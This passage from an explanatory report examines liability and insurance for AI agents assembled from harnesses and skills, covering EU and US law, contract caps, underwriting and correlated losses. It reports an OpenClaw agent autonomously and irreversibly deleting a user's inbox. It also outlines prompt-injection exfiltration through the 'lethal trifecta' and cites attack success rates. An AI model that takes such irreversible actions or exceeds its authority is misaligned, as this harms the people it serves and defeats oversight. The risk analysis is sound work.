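| No known progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Some of the others have probably made progress since August, as the Netherlands and Slovakia were on course to adopt their laws in the autumn. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. As of 4 December, Austria's draft had not yet become a government bill. Northern Ireland must also adopt the rules, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

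If a country misses the deadline, victims there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, but courts have to interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. The owner of the photos may therefore have a stronger claim in Germany than in Spain for a while.

### Who counts as a manufacturer

The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on the user's computer or in the cloud, which settles an old argument. This clearly includes harnesses and AI systems. Skills are harder to classify because the directive doesn't treat information, such as the content of an e-book or "mere source code", as a product. A skill with scripts is probably software. A skill that consists only of written instructions looks more like an e-book, except that an agent acts on it.

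Most hobbyists are exempt because the directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Posting the software on an open repository doesn't normally end the exemption. But a company that gives away a skill as part of its business is still a manufacturer. If a company builds a hobbyist's skill into an agent it sells, the company, not the hobbyist, is liable for the skill's defects.

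The law is clearest when one company sells a finished agent with both photo skills inside. That company is the manufacturer of the whole agent and is liable for any defective component it put in. The makers of the two skills could be liable too, but a component maker has a defence if the fault comes from the design of the finished product. Skills that cause damage only in combination seem to fit that defence well, so the seller would probably bear the loss.

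When users install the skills themselves, the combination may have no manufacturer. A harness maker is responsible for skills that it supplies, authorises or presents as part of its product. It doesn't become responsible merely by making installation possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid others. The European Parliament and Council give the example of a smart television whose maker presents it as including a video app that the buyer has to download from another company. Both the television's maker and the app's maker are liable for defects in the app. Unlike a harness with an empty skills folder, one advertised as having a photo skill would resemble that television.

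A marketplace is liable mainly as a last resort. To be liable this way, it must let consumers buy from traders and give the impression that it, or a trader under its control, supplies the product. Even then, it can avoid liability by naming a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request.

A deployer can also become a manufacturer by substantially modifying a product and then selling it or putting it into service in a business. Where product safety law sets no other threshold, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

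- It changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's risk assessment didn't foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

Adding a payroll skill to the office assistant probably meets the second condition. Whether it meets the first is doubtful, because a harness maker that invites people to install skills has presumably foreseen that they will. The definition of a manufacturer also includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, which might describe a firm that assembles its own agent. Januschewsky thinks that purely internal use of AI doesn't make a firm a manufacturer. This is more plausible for someone who types questions into a chatbot than for a firm that has combined a model, a harness and twenty skills.

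### When a working skill is defective

A skill can be legally defective even if it does everything its description promises. Courts have to ask whether the product provides the safety the public is entitled to expect, and consider the "reasonably foreseeable effect" on it of other products that people can be expected to use with it.

This gives the owner of the photos a reasonable case against the maker of the photo skill. Many programs empty temporary folders, so the maker should have expected one to be present. The maker of the cleanup skill has a better defence, since people don't normally keep the only copy of anything in a temporary folder. The harness may also be defective if it lets an agent delete thousands of files without the user's approval.

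More unusual pairs would be harder to judge. An author can't foresee every pair but can consider the types of skill that might be combined with theirs. The author of a mail skill should expect some agents to also have access to confidential files, even without knowing which payroll skill will provide that access.

A long list of warnings doesn't make an unsafe product safe under the directive. Manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the fault, but courts must judge this by the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not by what the manufacturer knew. Anyone who ran the two photo skills together could have found that fault. Since the defence depends on the state of knowledge and not on cost, a manufacturer that skipped a test because it wasn't worth the money could still be liable, while under negligence it might not be. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue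 to exclude this defence, and Germany will keep it with an exception for genetic engineering.

Manufacturers can usually avoid liability for defects that arise after a product reaches the market, but not when the defect comes from an update under their control, such as the Tuesday update to the mail skill, or from their failure to supply a security update. Their liability isn't reduced because an attacker exploited the defect, but it can be reduced if the injured person was also at fault, for example by ignoring an update that would have prevented the damage.

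### Proving which part failed

The victim has to prove the damage, the defect and the connection between them. Courts must presume that a product was defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence after the victim has made a plausible claim,
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in normal use, as when a glass bottle explodes.

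If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. When a case is so complicated that proof would be excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its connection to the damage, is likely. Someone harmed by an AI system doesn't have to explain how it works. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

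The presumptions help most when only one component could be at fault. An agent that destroys the family photos has obviously malfunctioned, but it's much less obvious that either skill did, since both followed their descriptions.

Suppose exactly one of three products, the photo skill, the cleanup skill or the harness, was defective, and the evidence points equally to each. Each then has a one in three chance of being the defective one. If a court takes "likely" to mean more than 50%, the victim can't use the easier standard against any of the manufacturers. But if the court finds two of the products defective, the victim can collect the full amount from either of those products' manufacturers.

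Disclosure may break such a tie, because the victim can demand the company's test results and logs. If the company withholds them, it faces a presumption against it. If it never tested the skills together, it has no results to withhold, but a court can still require it to compile the evidence it does have.

### Losses the directive leaves out

Only people can claim compensation, not companies, and only for some kinds of loss.

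| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| An agent's mistake injures someone | Yes, including medically recognised psychological harm |
| An agent deletes private family photos | Yes, unless the owner can restore them at no cost |
| An agent deletes photos that a freelancer also uses for work | No, because the data has a professional use |
| An agent deletes a firm's invoices | No, for the same reason |
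| An agent emails a salary list to a customer | No, because a privacy violation isn't enough by itself |
| An agent agrees to an unwanted 24,000-franc sponsorship | No, because the loss is purely financial |

These exclusions matter a lot for agents, which mostly work with information and money. Even if the office assistant were indisputably defective, the firm could not recover the cost of dealing with the leak under the directive. The new directive drops the 1985 directive's €500 deductible for property damage, which makes small consumer claims more practical.

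The employees have another option, because the directive doesn't affect data protection law. Under Article 82 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, they can claim compensation for financial and emotional harm from the firm that controlled their data. The firm avoids liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible, which would be difficult because it chose both skills. The employees don't have to work out which skill failed, though the firm would need to in order to recover the money from somebody else.

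National contract and negligence law can still cover business losses. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove, but the Commission withdrew it. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets duties that apply before anything goes wrong, but it doesn't give victims compensation. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants. These duties fall mainly on the provider, usually the company that develops the system.

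These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Most of the Act's other rules and the authorities' enforcement powers have applied since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, 2026).

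An office assistant that handles email and invoices probably isn't high-risk. But a deployer can become a provider under the European Commission's *Article 25* if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. If the firm installed a skill to rank job applicants, for example, it could take on the provider's duties, including risk management, technical documentation and logging. The original provider would have to cooperate unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

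The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with the companies that supply its tools and components, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, so the rule does not apply to many skill authors. Developers of general-purpose models have a separate duty to give documentation to the companies that build on their models.

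It isn't yet clear when adding a component counts as a substantial modification. The think tank report *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (CERRE, 2026) says that in June the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on that question and on supply-chain duties.

Neither example fits the high-risk rules well, because the Act classifies a system mainly by its purpose. Managing photos or sending email is an ordinary purpose, even when two skills interact badly. The Act could matter more for an agent that ranks applicants. Under the product liability directive, a court can presume a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule, but victims can't rely on the postponed duties for this until those duties apply.

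### Component makers in American law

American product liability law varies by state, and courts often refer to a summary called the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*. Under its component parts doctrine, a component maker is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the maker substantially participated in integrating it into a product and the integration made the product defective.

The makers of the two photo skills would have a good defence under this doctrine. Neither helped design the user's agent, and each can argue that its own skill was sound. A company that helped a customer choose and connect the skills would have a weaker defence.

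Asbestos cases deal with products from different companies that became dangerous when used together. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), California's highest court held that a manufacturer generally isn't liable for harm from another company's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm or it participated substantially in creating a harmful combined use.

The US Supreme Court went further in *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), a case about equipment on Navy ships. It held that a manufacturer must warn users if its product requires another part, the manufacturer has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous, and it has no reason to think users will realise this. The ruling covers only maritime law, but if the same test applied to agents, the maker of a harness might have to warn about dangerous models, because a harness requires a model. The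 test wouldn't oblige the maker of a mail skill to warn about payroll skills, because a mail skill doesn't require one.

American courts have not settled whether to treat software as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a product liability case proceed against the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations. Other courts don't have to follow this early ruling.

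Even if software is a product, American courts usually don't allow product liability claims for purely financial losses. The firm's costs from the leaked salary list would probably fall into that category. The photo owner would also have to persuade a court that digital photos count as damaged property.

### Responsibility for what an agent does

Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law appears in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, and the law firm Baker Botts describes it as narrow but targeted.

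The statute stops everyone from blaming the agent, but it leaves open the defences that matter most when two skills fail together. The author of the mail skill, for example, can still argue that the leak was unforeseeable, that the skill didn't cause it, or that the firm was more at fault for choosing the combination.

American contract law also tends to hold a business to the agreements its software makes. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. If a firm's agent accepted an expensive sponsorship, the firm couldn't get out of it merely by showing that nobody had read the offer, although it might have other defences.

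*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is an early Canadian case on a firm's responsibility for its chatbot. A chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The airline's policy, on another page of the same site, didn't allow this. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said, which the tribunal understood as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that argument, found negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

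The decision came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning helps people outside the firm who bring claims. If two skills in the office assistant had together produced a wrong price, a customer who relied on that price could make the same argument without knowing the skills existed. The tribunal didn't have to decide how Air Canada might share the loss with a software supplier, and that is the harder question when a combination fails.

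### What the contracts offer

A firm that wants compensation for its own losses often has to rely on its contracts. If it gets a free skill under the MIT licence, a common open-source licence, it has almost nothing to rely on. The licence provides the software "as is", without any warranty, and excludes the author's liability in contract, tort or otherwise. These terms apply whether the skill failed alone or in combination.

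Paid services usually limit liability instead of excluding it completely. The table lists the general liability caps from terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published for US customers before 2026. The caps have exceptions, and companies revise such terms often.

| Customer | Most the company will pay |
|---|---|
| OpenAI consumer | Fees from the past 12 months or $100, whichever is greater |
| Anthropic consumer | Fees from the past six months or $100, whichever is greater |
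| Business customer of either | Fees from the past 12 months |

If the small firm pays a model developer $200 a month, it can normally recover at most $2,400. That is less than 5% of a $50,000 loss, and the firm would first have to show that the developer had broken the contract. OpenAI also tells customers in its terms to check whether output is accurate and suitable for their purpose, using human review where appropriate. A firm that let its assistant send email unchecked would have trouble blaming the model developer.

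Both companies promise to defend business customers against some intellectual property claims and to cover the resulting legal costs and damages. This indemnity wouldn't help with a leaked salary list or deleted files. It also excludes intellectual property claims that arise from combining the service with products the developer didn't supply. A firm whose agent uses twenty outside skills could easily fall within that exclusion.

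Under OpenAI's business terms, customers also indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims about the applications they build on its models. If the employees on the salary list sued OpenAI, the firm could have to pay for OpenAI's defence as well as its own.

Platforms protect themselves in similar ways. GitHub's standard terms exclude liability for lost profits and data. Users also agree to release GitHub from claims about disputes with other users and to indemnify it against claims arising from their use of the service. A firm that downloads a bad skill from GitHub is therefore unlikely to recover much from GitHub or the skill's author.

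Some companies that offer finished agents also make their customers bear losses. JPMorgan does this with its AI agent, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The EU directive wouldn't help a client who lost only money, even if the bank sold the agent under its own name.

### Who can escape the small print

Third parties generally aren't bound by contracts they never signed, so the employees on the salary list can sue without being limited by the $2,400 cap or the MIT licence. They still need a legal claim, and a skill author might not have owed them a duty of care.

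Under the EU's product liability directive, no contract or licence can limit or exclude a manufacturer's liability to an injured person, and national law can't cap it. If a company supplied the photo skill under the MIT licence as part of its business, the licence's disclaimer wouldn't stop a claim for the lost photos. A hobbyist wouldn't be liable under the directive, because it exempts non-commercial open-source software. In disputes the directive doesn't cover, EU consumer law lets courts strike out unfair standard terms.

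American consumers have less protection. Courts often refuse to enforce clauses that limit liability for physical injury, but they are more likely to enforce caps on liability for financial losses. In most places, businesses have the hardest time getting out of these clauses, because courts assume that they can read and negotiate a contract. Many legal systems make an exception for deliberate harm. In California, for example, a contract can't excuse a party from its own fraud or wilful injury.

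The EU directive's ban on limiting liability protects only the injured person, so companies can still divide the cost among themselves. A manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product may even agree in advance not to seek repayment from that company if the software proves defective. A company that sold the home agent with both photo skills inside would have to pay the owner even if its terms disclaimed liability, and it might already have signed away its claims against the makers of the skills.

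## How insurers underwrite agents they cannot fully inspect

A firm that can't recover losses from its suppliers can insure against them. The insurer first has to decide whether to accept the firm, on what terms and at what price. This decision, called underwriting, is difficult when the insurer can't see how the firm's AI agent will behave.

### How an insurer builds a premium

A premium has four ingredients:

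premium = expected frequency × expected cost + expenses + margin for uncertainty.

Suppose an insurer expects 100 office assistants to cause eight claims a year, averaging $12,500 each. Expected claim costs are 0.08 × $12,500 = $1,000 per policy. Adding $400 for expenses and a $300 margin brings the premium to $1,700. But if the true frequency could be anywhere from 2 to 32 claims per 100 assistants, expected claim costs could range from $250 to $4,000 per policy, and $1,700 might be far too much or far too little.

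Insurers normally narrow that range with past claims. A small group's record is mostly luck, however, so actuaries blend it with the average for a wider group. The weight on the group's own record is its credibility,

*Z* = *n*/(*n* + *k*)

where *n* is the number of policy-years (one customer insured for one year is one policy-year). The constant *k* is larger when claims vary a lot by chance and smaller when groups really do differ from one another.

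With *k* = 450, a group with 50 policy-years gets a weight of 50/500, or 10%. If its claims averaged $3,000 a year and the wider average is $1,000, the insurer's estimate is 0.1 × $3,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $1,200, which is only 20% above the wider average even though the group's claims were three times that average.

Dividing customers into finer groups makes each record thinner. The table starts with 6,000 policy-years of office assistants and spreads them evenly.

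| How the insurer groups them | Groups | Policy-years in each | Weight on own record |
|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 1 | 6,000 | 93% |
| By model and harness | 12 | 500 | 53% |
| By model, harness and five common skills | 384 | 16 | 3% |
| By exact configuration | 12,582,912 | 0.0005 | 0.0001% |

The table keeps *k* at 450. Finer groups may differ more from one another, which would lower *k* and raise the weights, but the weight in the last row would still be too low to be useful. Updates also make old claims less relevant. If insurers collect 500 policy-years of data on a pairing of model and harness in a year, and a new version is released every quarter, only about 125 of those policy-years come from the current version, and the weight falls from 53% to 22%.

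Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, argues that insurers can't wait for a full claims history, because policy wording and buying habits will be established before one exists. Insurers can make better use of the claims they have by pooling them. If ten insurers with 50 policy-years each did so, the weight given to their claims experience would rise from 10% to 53%. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists incident data collection among eight things the market needs. Zhu adds that insurers should record AI-specific causes from the first claim, or the evidence will be lost in general categories such as "cyber".

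### What cyber insurers did without data

Insurers have sold cover with little data before. According to getAbstract's summary of a book on cyber insurance, AIG began insuring internet businesses in 1997, with premiums starting at $2,500 a year and a 25% discount for having a security certificate.

Twenty years later, many insurers still set prices crudely. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, by Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, examined insurers' policies, security questionnaires and pricing formulas. According to its abstract, quoted in Schneier's *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies* (2017), many insurers charged a simple flat rate based on expected loss. Others adjusted for the customer's revenue, its industry or the amount of cover. Only the more sophisticated formulas used the customer's answers about its security.

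Insurers have since come to rely on several substitutes for claims data. Pain and Romanosky (2026), in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, a report for an association of insurers, describe most of them:

- **Questionnaires** ask applicants about their own security.
- **Required controls** are a condition of cover. Allianz, for example, turned down an airport that lacked, among other things, a second login check for remote access.
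- **Outside scans** look for weaknesses in systems that are visible from the internet, but see little of what is inside.
- **Scenarios** describe a particular event, such as a ransomware attack, and estimate what it would cost.

The best evidence on how insurers use this information comes from Dingchen Ning's study of a large American broker's records of policies sold from 2019 to 2022, which Pain and Romanosky's report summarises. Firms with higher cyber risk were more likely to buy insurance, which is consistent with adverse selection. Insurers relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves, although outside security scores may predict claims better. A firm's score had little effect on its premium, and insurers managed their risk mostly by capping cover.

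Ning found no sign that firms became riskier after buying insurance, which is some reassurance about moral hazard. But the finding may not carry over to agents, because a firm can add a skill to an agent in seconds, far faster than it can change most of its security.

The evidence that insurance improves security is weaker. In a survey by Delinea, 96% of companies had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them. Delinea sells such products, and buying one doesn't guarantee fewer breaches. Another study found fewer breach claims among organisations that regularly test their response plans, though those organisations are probably more careful in other ways too. Discounts alone may not achieve much. Pain and Romanosky point out that saving $10,000 on a policy with a $100,000 limit is unlikely to persuade a firm to spend $100,000 on security.

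Many standard controls also don't fit agents. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Erin Kenneally examined 357 public AI incidents and found that no standard cyber control would have helped in 329 of them. Kenneally runs a company that aims to supply underwriters with better evidence, and publicly reported incidents aren't a random sample. Still, it makes sense that these controls would often not help, because passwords and software patches keep intruders out, and the office assistant already had permission to read the salary list and send email.

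### Rating what an agent may do

Zhu proposes making the agent's authority a main factor in the premium. The insurer would ask whether the agent can make payments, write to outsiders, change live software, decide on job applicants or control machinery, and which of these actions need a person's approval. A model that poses a modest risk when drafting letters for someone to check poses a much larger one when running a payment system.

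This approach can limit the cost of a failure even when nobody knows how likely the failure is. Suppose the office assistant can pay invoices of up to $500 without approval, can make at most 20 payments a day, and has its payments reviewed every two days. The most it can lose between reviews is $500 × 20 × 2 = $20,000. With a payment limit of $5,000, the maximum loss would be $200,000. The insurer doesn't need to know which model or skills the firm uses, as long as something outside the agent, such as the bank, enforces the limits. If the harness enforces them, a new harness could remove them.

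Whether the harm can be undone also matters. A bank can sometimes recover a duplicate payment, and a firm with nightly backups loses at most a day's files, but nobody can reliably take back a salary list that a customer has read.

Zhu's pricing method starts with an inventory of what the agent does and may change, then considers the firm's controls. The insurer lists possible losses, estimates their cost from similar claims in older types of insurance, and checks which suppliers its customers share. For the office assistant, the list might look like this, with invented figures:

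| Loss | Yearly chance | Cost | Expected claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong payment | 5% | $6,000 | $300 |
| Confidential email to an outsider | 1% | $50,000 | $500 |
| Deleted files | 2% | $10,000 | $200 |

The total is $1,000. If the firm requires approval for every attachment sent outside the company, and this stops 60% of the leaks, the total falls to $700. The insurer still has to guess the probabilities, and the 60% depends on whether employees read what they approve.

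Particular combinations of abilities can also be a rating factor. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, discuss what Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to content from strangers, and a way to send information out. An attacker can use that content to make the agent send out the private data. The office assistant has all three abilities once it can read payroll files and handle email. An underwriter can ask about these abilities without knowing the names of the agent's skills. But Leung and colleagues find that public insurance products don't appear to price this kind of configuration risk directly.

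Insurers cannot price a policy accurately from an agent's authority alone. In the HarnessRisk tests, attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded 12.6% of the time in Nanobot and 54.7% in OpenClaw. Suppose two firms, one using each harness, give their agents the same authority, and attack claims are proportional to those rates. If the Nanobot firm's claims cost the insurer $200 a year, the OpenClaw firm's cost about $870. If the insurer charges both firms about $535, the safer one has a reason to leave, which is how adverse selection starts.

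An insurer could reduce this problem by paying for tests itself. At the earlier price of $7,360 per configuration, testing all 12 pairings of model and harness would cost $88,320, or less than $15 for each of 6,000 policies. An insurer can therefore afford tests that would be too expensive for most of its customers.

### What the deleted inbox left behind

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta Superintelligence Labs. *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, Li's article for the Casualty Actuarial Society, describes the deletion as autonomous, immediate and irreversible. In another reported case, an OpenClaw agent escalated a dispute with an insurer, which reopened an investigation. Li writes that in both cases it was hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent had done and why. The audit trail was thin, and an agent may not behave the same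 way twice.

If an insurer can't identify the cause of a loss because records are missing, it can't tell whether the policy covers the loss, whether a supplier should reimburse it, or whether other customers run the same risk. Zhu therefore suggests a clause that makes payment conditional on keeping the relevant prompts, tool records, version histories and approvals, where reasonably available. The exception for records that aren't reasonably available matters to small firms, which may be using a harness that records very little.

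A log should also record actions, not only the model's account of them. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures agents, recommends recording inputs, tool calls, permissions and results, and treating a model's summary of its own reasoning as unverified. It makes these recommendations in its *Response to Consultation*, addressed to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

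### What insurers sold in 2026

Several specialists and large insurers now offer cover that names AI. The table uses the companies' own descriptions of their products, as reported by Leung and colleagues, Zhu and Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*.

| Seller | What it says it covers | Published limit | Test or information required |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Liability for agent failures | $50 million | Audit against its AIUC-1 standard |
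| Armilla | Liability for AI errors and poor performance | $25 million | Not given |
| Munich Re, aiSure | AI performance below an agreed level | Not given | Agreed performance measures |
| HSB, part of Munich Re | Lawsuits over a small business's use of AI | Not given | Not given |
| Cowbell | A small firm's own losses and claims against it | Not given | Information on monitoring, autonomy and governance |

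These descriptions give no standard prices, and marketing can describe more coverage than a contract provides. Leung and colleagues compared 26 insurance products and exclusions with 55 AI threats, and counted a threat as covered if the seller's public materials said it was. By that measure, AIUC's product covered 44 threats and Armilla's covered 30. They call the overall count an upper bound because reading the contracts would probably reduce it.

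Cowbell's policy, launched in November, comes closest to the small firm's needs. Cowbell says the policy covers incidents in which an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or exposes data. One of its examples is an agent that misreads approval records and pays for cancelled orders. Cowbell sells the policy on a "non-admitted" basis, which in the United States generally means that state guarantee funds won't pay claims if the insurer fails.

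Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, reports AIUC's estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may still be in conventional policies rather than dedicated ones. Some insurers are now rewriting those conventional policies to exclude AI.

### What a certificate is worth

AIUC offers insurance, audits and certification together, as Fortune (2025) reported at its launch. BSI, which audits companies' operational controls for the certificate, says it combines those audits with adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave. According to Fieldguide, which sells AI software to auditors, the tests are run on the deployed system every quarter, with full recertification each year.

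A certificate is much more informative than a questionnaire, but it covers only what someone chose to test. Zeltser, who criticizes the scheme's structure, notes that the vendor chooses its own auditor and decides which agent to certify, including its tools and data flows. AIUC accredits the auditors and does the technical testing itself. A vendor could have its agent certified with three safe tools, then sell it to a firm that adds twenty untested skills.

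Selling insurance could make AIUC a stricter tester, because lax certificates would lead to claims. Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026) reports a similar argument from Harbor, which also measures and insures AI agents. But Leung and colleagues describe AIUC and Armilla as managing general agents, which usually sell and underwrite policies on behalf of insurers that pay the claims. Such a company has less reason to be strict unless its own pay falls when claims rise.

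### A skill added the day after the inspection

Suppose an insurer inspects the office assistant on Monday, approves it and charges $1,700. On Tuesday the firm adds a payroll skill. The price doesn't account for the new skill, and if the insurer will pay for any leak, the firm has less reason to test that skill. Firms that plan to make many such changes also have the most to gain from buying the policy.

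**Continuous monitoring** deals with both problems if the insurer can change the price or terms quickly. Harbor says it measures an agent again whenever its model, tools or data change, and blocks decisions that break the customer's rules. If an agent changed once a week, a full test each time would cost $382,720 a year (52 tests at $7,360), over 200 times the premium. Monitoring therefore has to rely mostly on cheap automatic checks, which are good at detecting new permissions but bad at finding rare faults. It can also miss changes on a skill author's own server. Some customers may refuse monitoring, since policyholders already worry that information they share with cyber insurers will raise their premiums.

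**A duty to give notice** costs less but depends on the firm's honesty. Zhu's sample clause requires notice of material changes that add connections, expand autonomy or remove approvals. Suppose reporting the payroll skill would add $300 to the premium. The firm has a 1% chance of a $50,000 leak, which the insurer could refuse to pay for if it discovered the unreported change. If the chance of discovery is 80%, not reporting costs the firm an expected $400, so it reports the skill. If the chance is 40%, the expected cost is $200, so it doesn't. Poor logs therefore encourage moral hazard by making discovery less likely, and the firms with the riskiest changes have the most to hide. An honest firm may also fail to report an update because it didn't notice it.

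**An approved list** limits cover to named systems, tools and permissions. A firm that strays from the list loses its cover, so it has a strong reason to comply. A list can also reduce adverse selection. If an insurer offers one policy with a short list for $1,200 and another without a list for $2,500, firms that expect to experiment will tend to choose the second and reveal their plans. Even with a list, approved skills can still change or combine badly.

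**Excluding changes** protects the insurer most. The insurer pays only for losses from the version it inspected, so the firm bears the full risk of anything it adds, and firms that frequently change their agents have little reason to buy. But an insured firm might put off a security update to keep its cover. It could also lose cover because a skill's author released an update overnight. The salary list leaked after such an update, so the firm would have been uninsured for the kind of accident it was worried about. Zhu warns against wording so narrow that ordinary model updates cancel the cover.

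A mixture of these is probably best. AIUC recommends an "approved operating envelope", which sets out the uses, tools and limits that an assessor has accepted. A change inside the envelope needs only a targeted check, while a change outside it needs a new decision. The firm could then add a skill that formats invoices after a targeted check, but would have to report one that sends data to a new service.

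Some faults will still occur inside the envelope, since a payroll skill can lead to a leak even if it adds no new permission. The insurer can make the firm bear part of that loss through a deductible, the amount the firm pays on each claim before the insurer pays anything. With a $10,000 deductible, the firm bears a fifth of a $50,000 leak. By the earlier stopping formula, it would then do about 45% of the best amount of testing, compared with none if the insurer paid for everything. The threat of a higher premium after a claim adds little incentive to test, because with *k* = 450 one year of the firm's own record gets a weight of only 1 in 451.

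## Shared failures, exclusions and the uninsured remainder

A deductible gives a firm a reason to be careful, but it doesn't protect an insurer from a fault that reaches thousands of customers in the same week. Insurers use the term "accumulation" for losses that many insured parties suffer at the same time from one shared cause. Fear of accumulation helps explain why insurers began excluding AI from ordinary business policies in 2025 and 2026.

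### When claims arrive together

Suppose an insurer sells *N* policies, each with a probability *p* of a claim this year. The correlation *ρ* between any two policies is 0 if their claims are unrelated and 1 if they always claim together. Each policy has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and each pair has a covariance of *ρp*(1 − *p*). Adding these up over all the policies and dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the share of customers who claim. Its square root, the standard deviation, is the typical gap between the actual share and the expected one:

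√(*p*(1 − *p*)(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*N*)).

The table shows this gap as a percentage of expected claims when *p* is 1%.

| Policies | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = 0.01 | *ρ* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 140% | 243% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 100% | 223% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 100% | 222% |

An insurer can make its results as steady as it likes by selling more policies, provided the claims are unrelated. If claims have a correlation of even 0.05, selling a hundred times as many policies barely helps, because it shrinks only the second term in the formula.

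Among 10,000 firms, a correlation of only 0.05 between firms' claims could mean that about 78 firms claim in each of 99 years out of 100, and about 2,314 claim in the remaining year. At $50,000 per claim, the insurer would pay $3.9 million in an ordinary year and $116 million in the bad year. An insurer with 50 years of records would still have a 60% chance of never having seen a bad year.

The insurer also has to keep enough money to survive that year. Expected claims are $500 per policy, so premiums bring in $5 million for claims and investors have to put up the other $111 million. If they want an extra 8% a year for the risk, that adds about $890 to each premium. If claims were unrelated, even a year with 130 claims would be very unusual, and holding the money to cover it would add only about $12 to each premium.

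Insurers normally pass some of this risk to reinsurers, which insure other insurers and spread their risk across unrelated disasters, such as floods in one country and earthquakes in another. But a faulty model can fail in every country on the same day. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that a pool of firms using the same model amounts to one large customer, and that cyber losses are easier to contain because a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others with the same software. But it also cites the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which one faulty security update crashed computers around the world, so cyber and AI risks seem to differ only in degree.

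### Varied agents built from the same parts

The freedom to assemble agents from parts spreads risk when a fault appears only in an unusual combination of parts, but concentrates it when the fault is in something that everybody chose. The table uses invented shares for 10,000 insured firms.

| Where the fault is | Firms exposed |
|---|---|
| A pair of skills, each chosen independently by 2% of firms | 4 |
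| A pair of skills in a collection that 5% of firms copied whole | 500 |
| One skill that 30% of firms use | 3,000 |
| A model that 40% of firms use | 4,000 |
| The same model, but only in one of three equally popular harnesses | about 1,330 |

The second row is realistic, since Yan and colleagues found whole skill collections copied into hundreds of projects. The fourth is too, because nearly all the agents in the 2025 AI Agent Index relied on models from three companies. An insurer could try to limit the number of customers using any one model. But with only three developers to choose from, at least a third of its customers would depend on the same one.

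Some of the measures that make testing affordable also make losses more likely to occur together. An approved list of fifty skills leaves far fewer pairs to test, but every firm then has the same fifty. Suppose 10,000 varied agents each have an independent 1% chance of a claim each year, so the insurer expects 100 claims. A well-tested standard package might cut that chance to 0.2% but add a 1 in 1,000 chance that every copy fails at once. Expected claims fall to about 30 a year, which is much better for the public, but the insurer must be prepared to pay 10,000 claims in one year.

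Zhu suggests a separate annual cap, called an aggregate, on the AI losses each policy pays for. The cap makes the worst case easier to calculate. It doesn't reduce the losses, and the customer or the victim bears whatever exceeds it.

Losses from a shared failure soon exceed what the insurance market can cover. If one model fault cost the clients of 10,000 firms $500,000 per firm, the losses would total $5 billion. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in late 2025, or 6% of that total.

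### Exclusions in general liability policies

Many American businesses hold commercial general liability insurance, which pays when they injure someone, damage property or commit certain other wrongs, such as defamation in an advertisement. Older policies usually don't mention AI, so they may cover AI losses by default, which insurers call "silent" cover.

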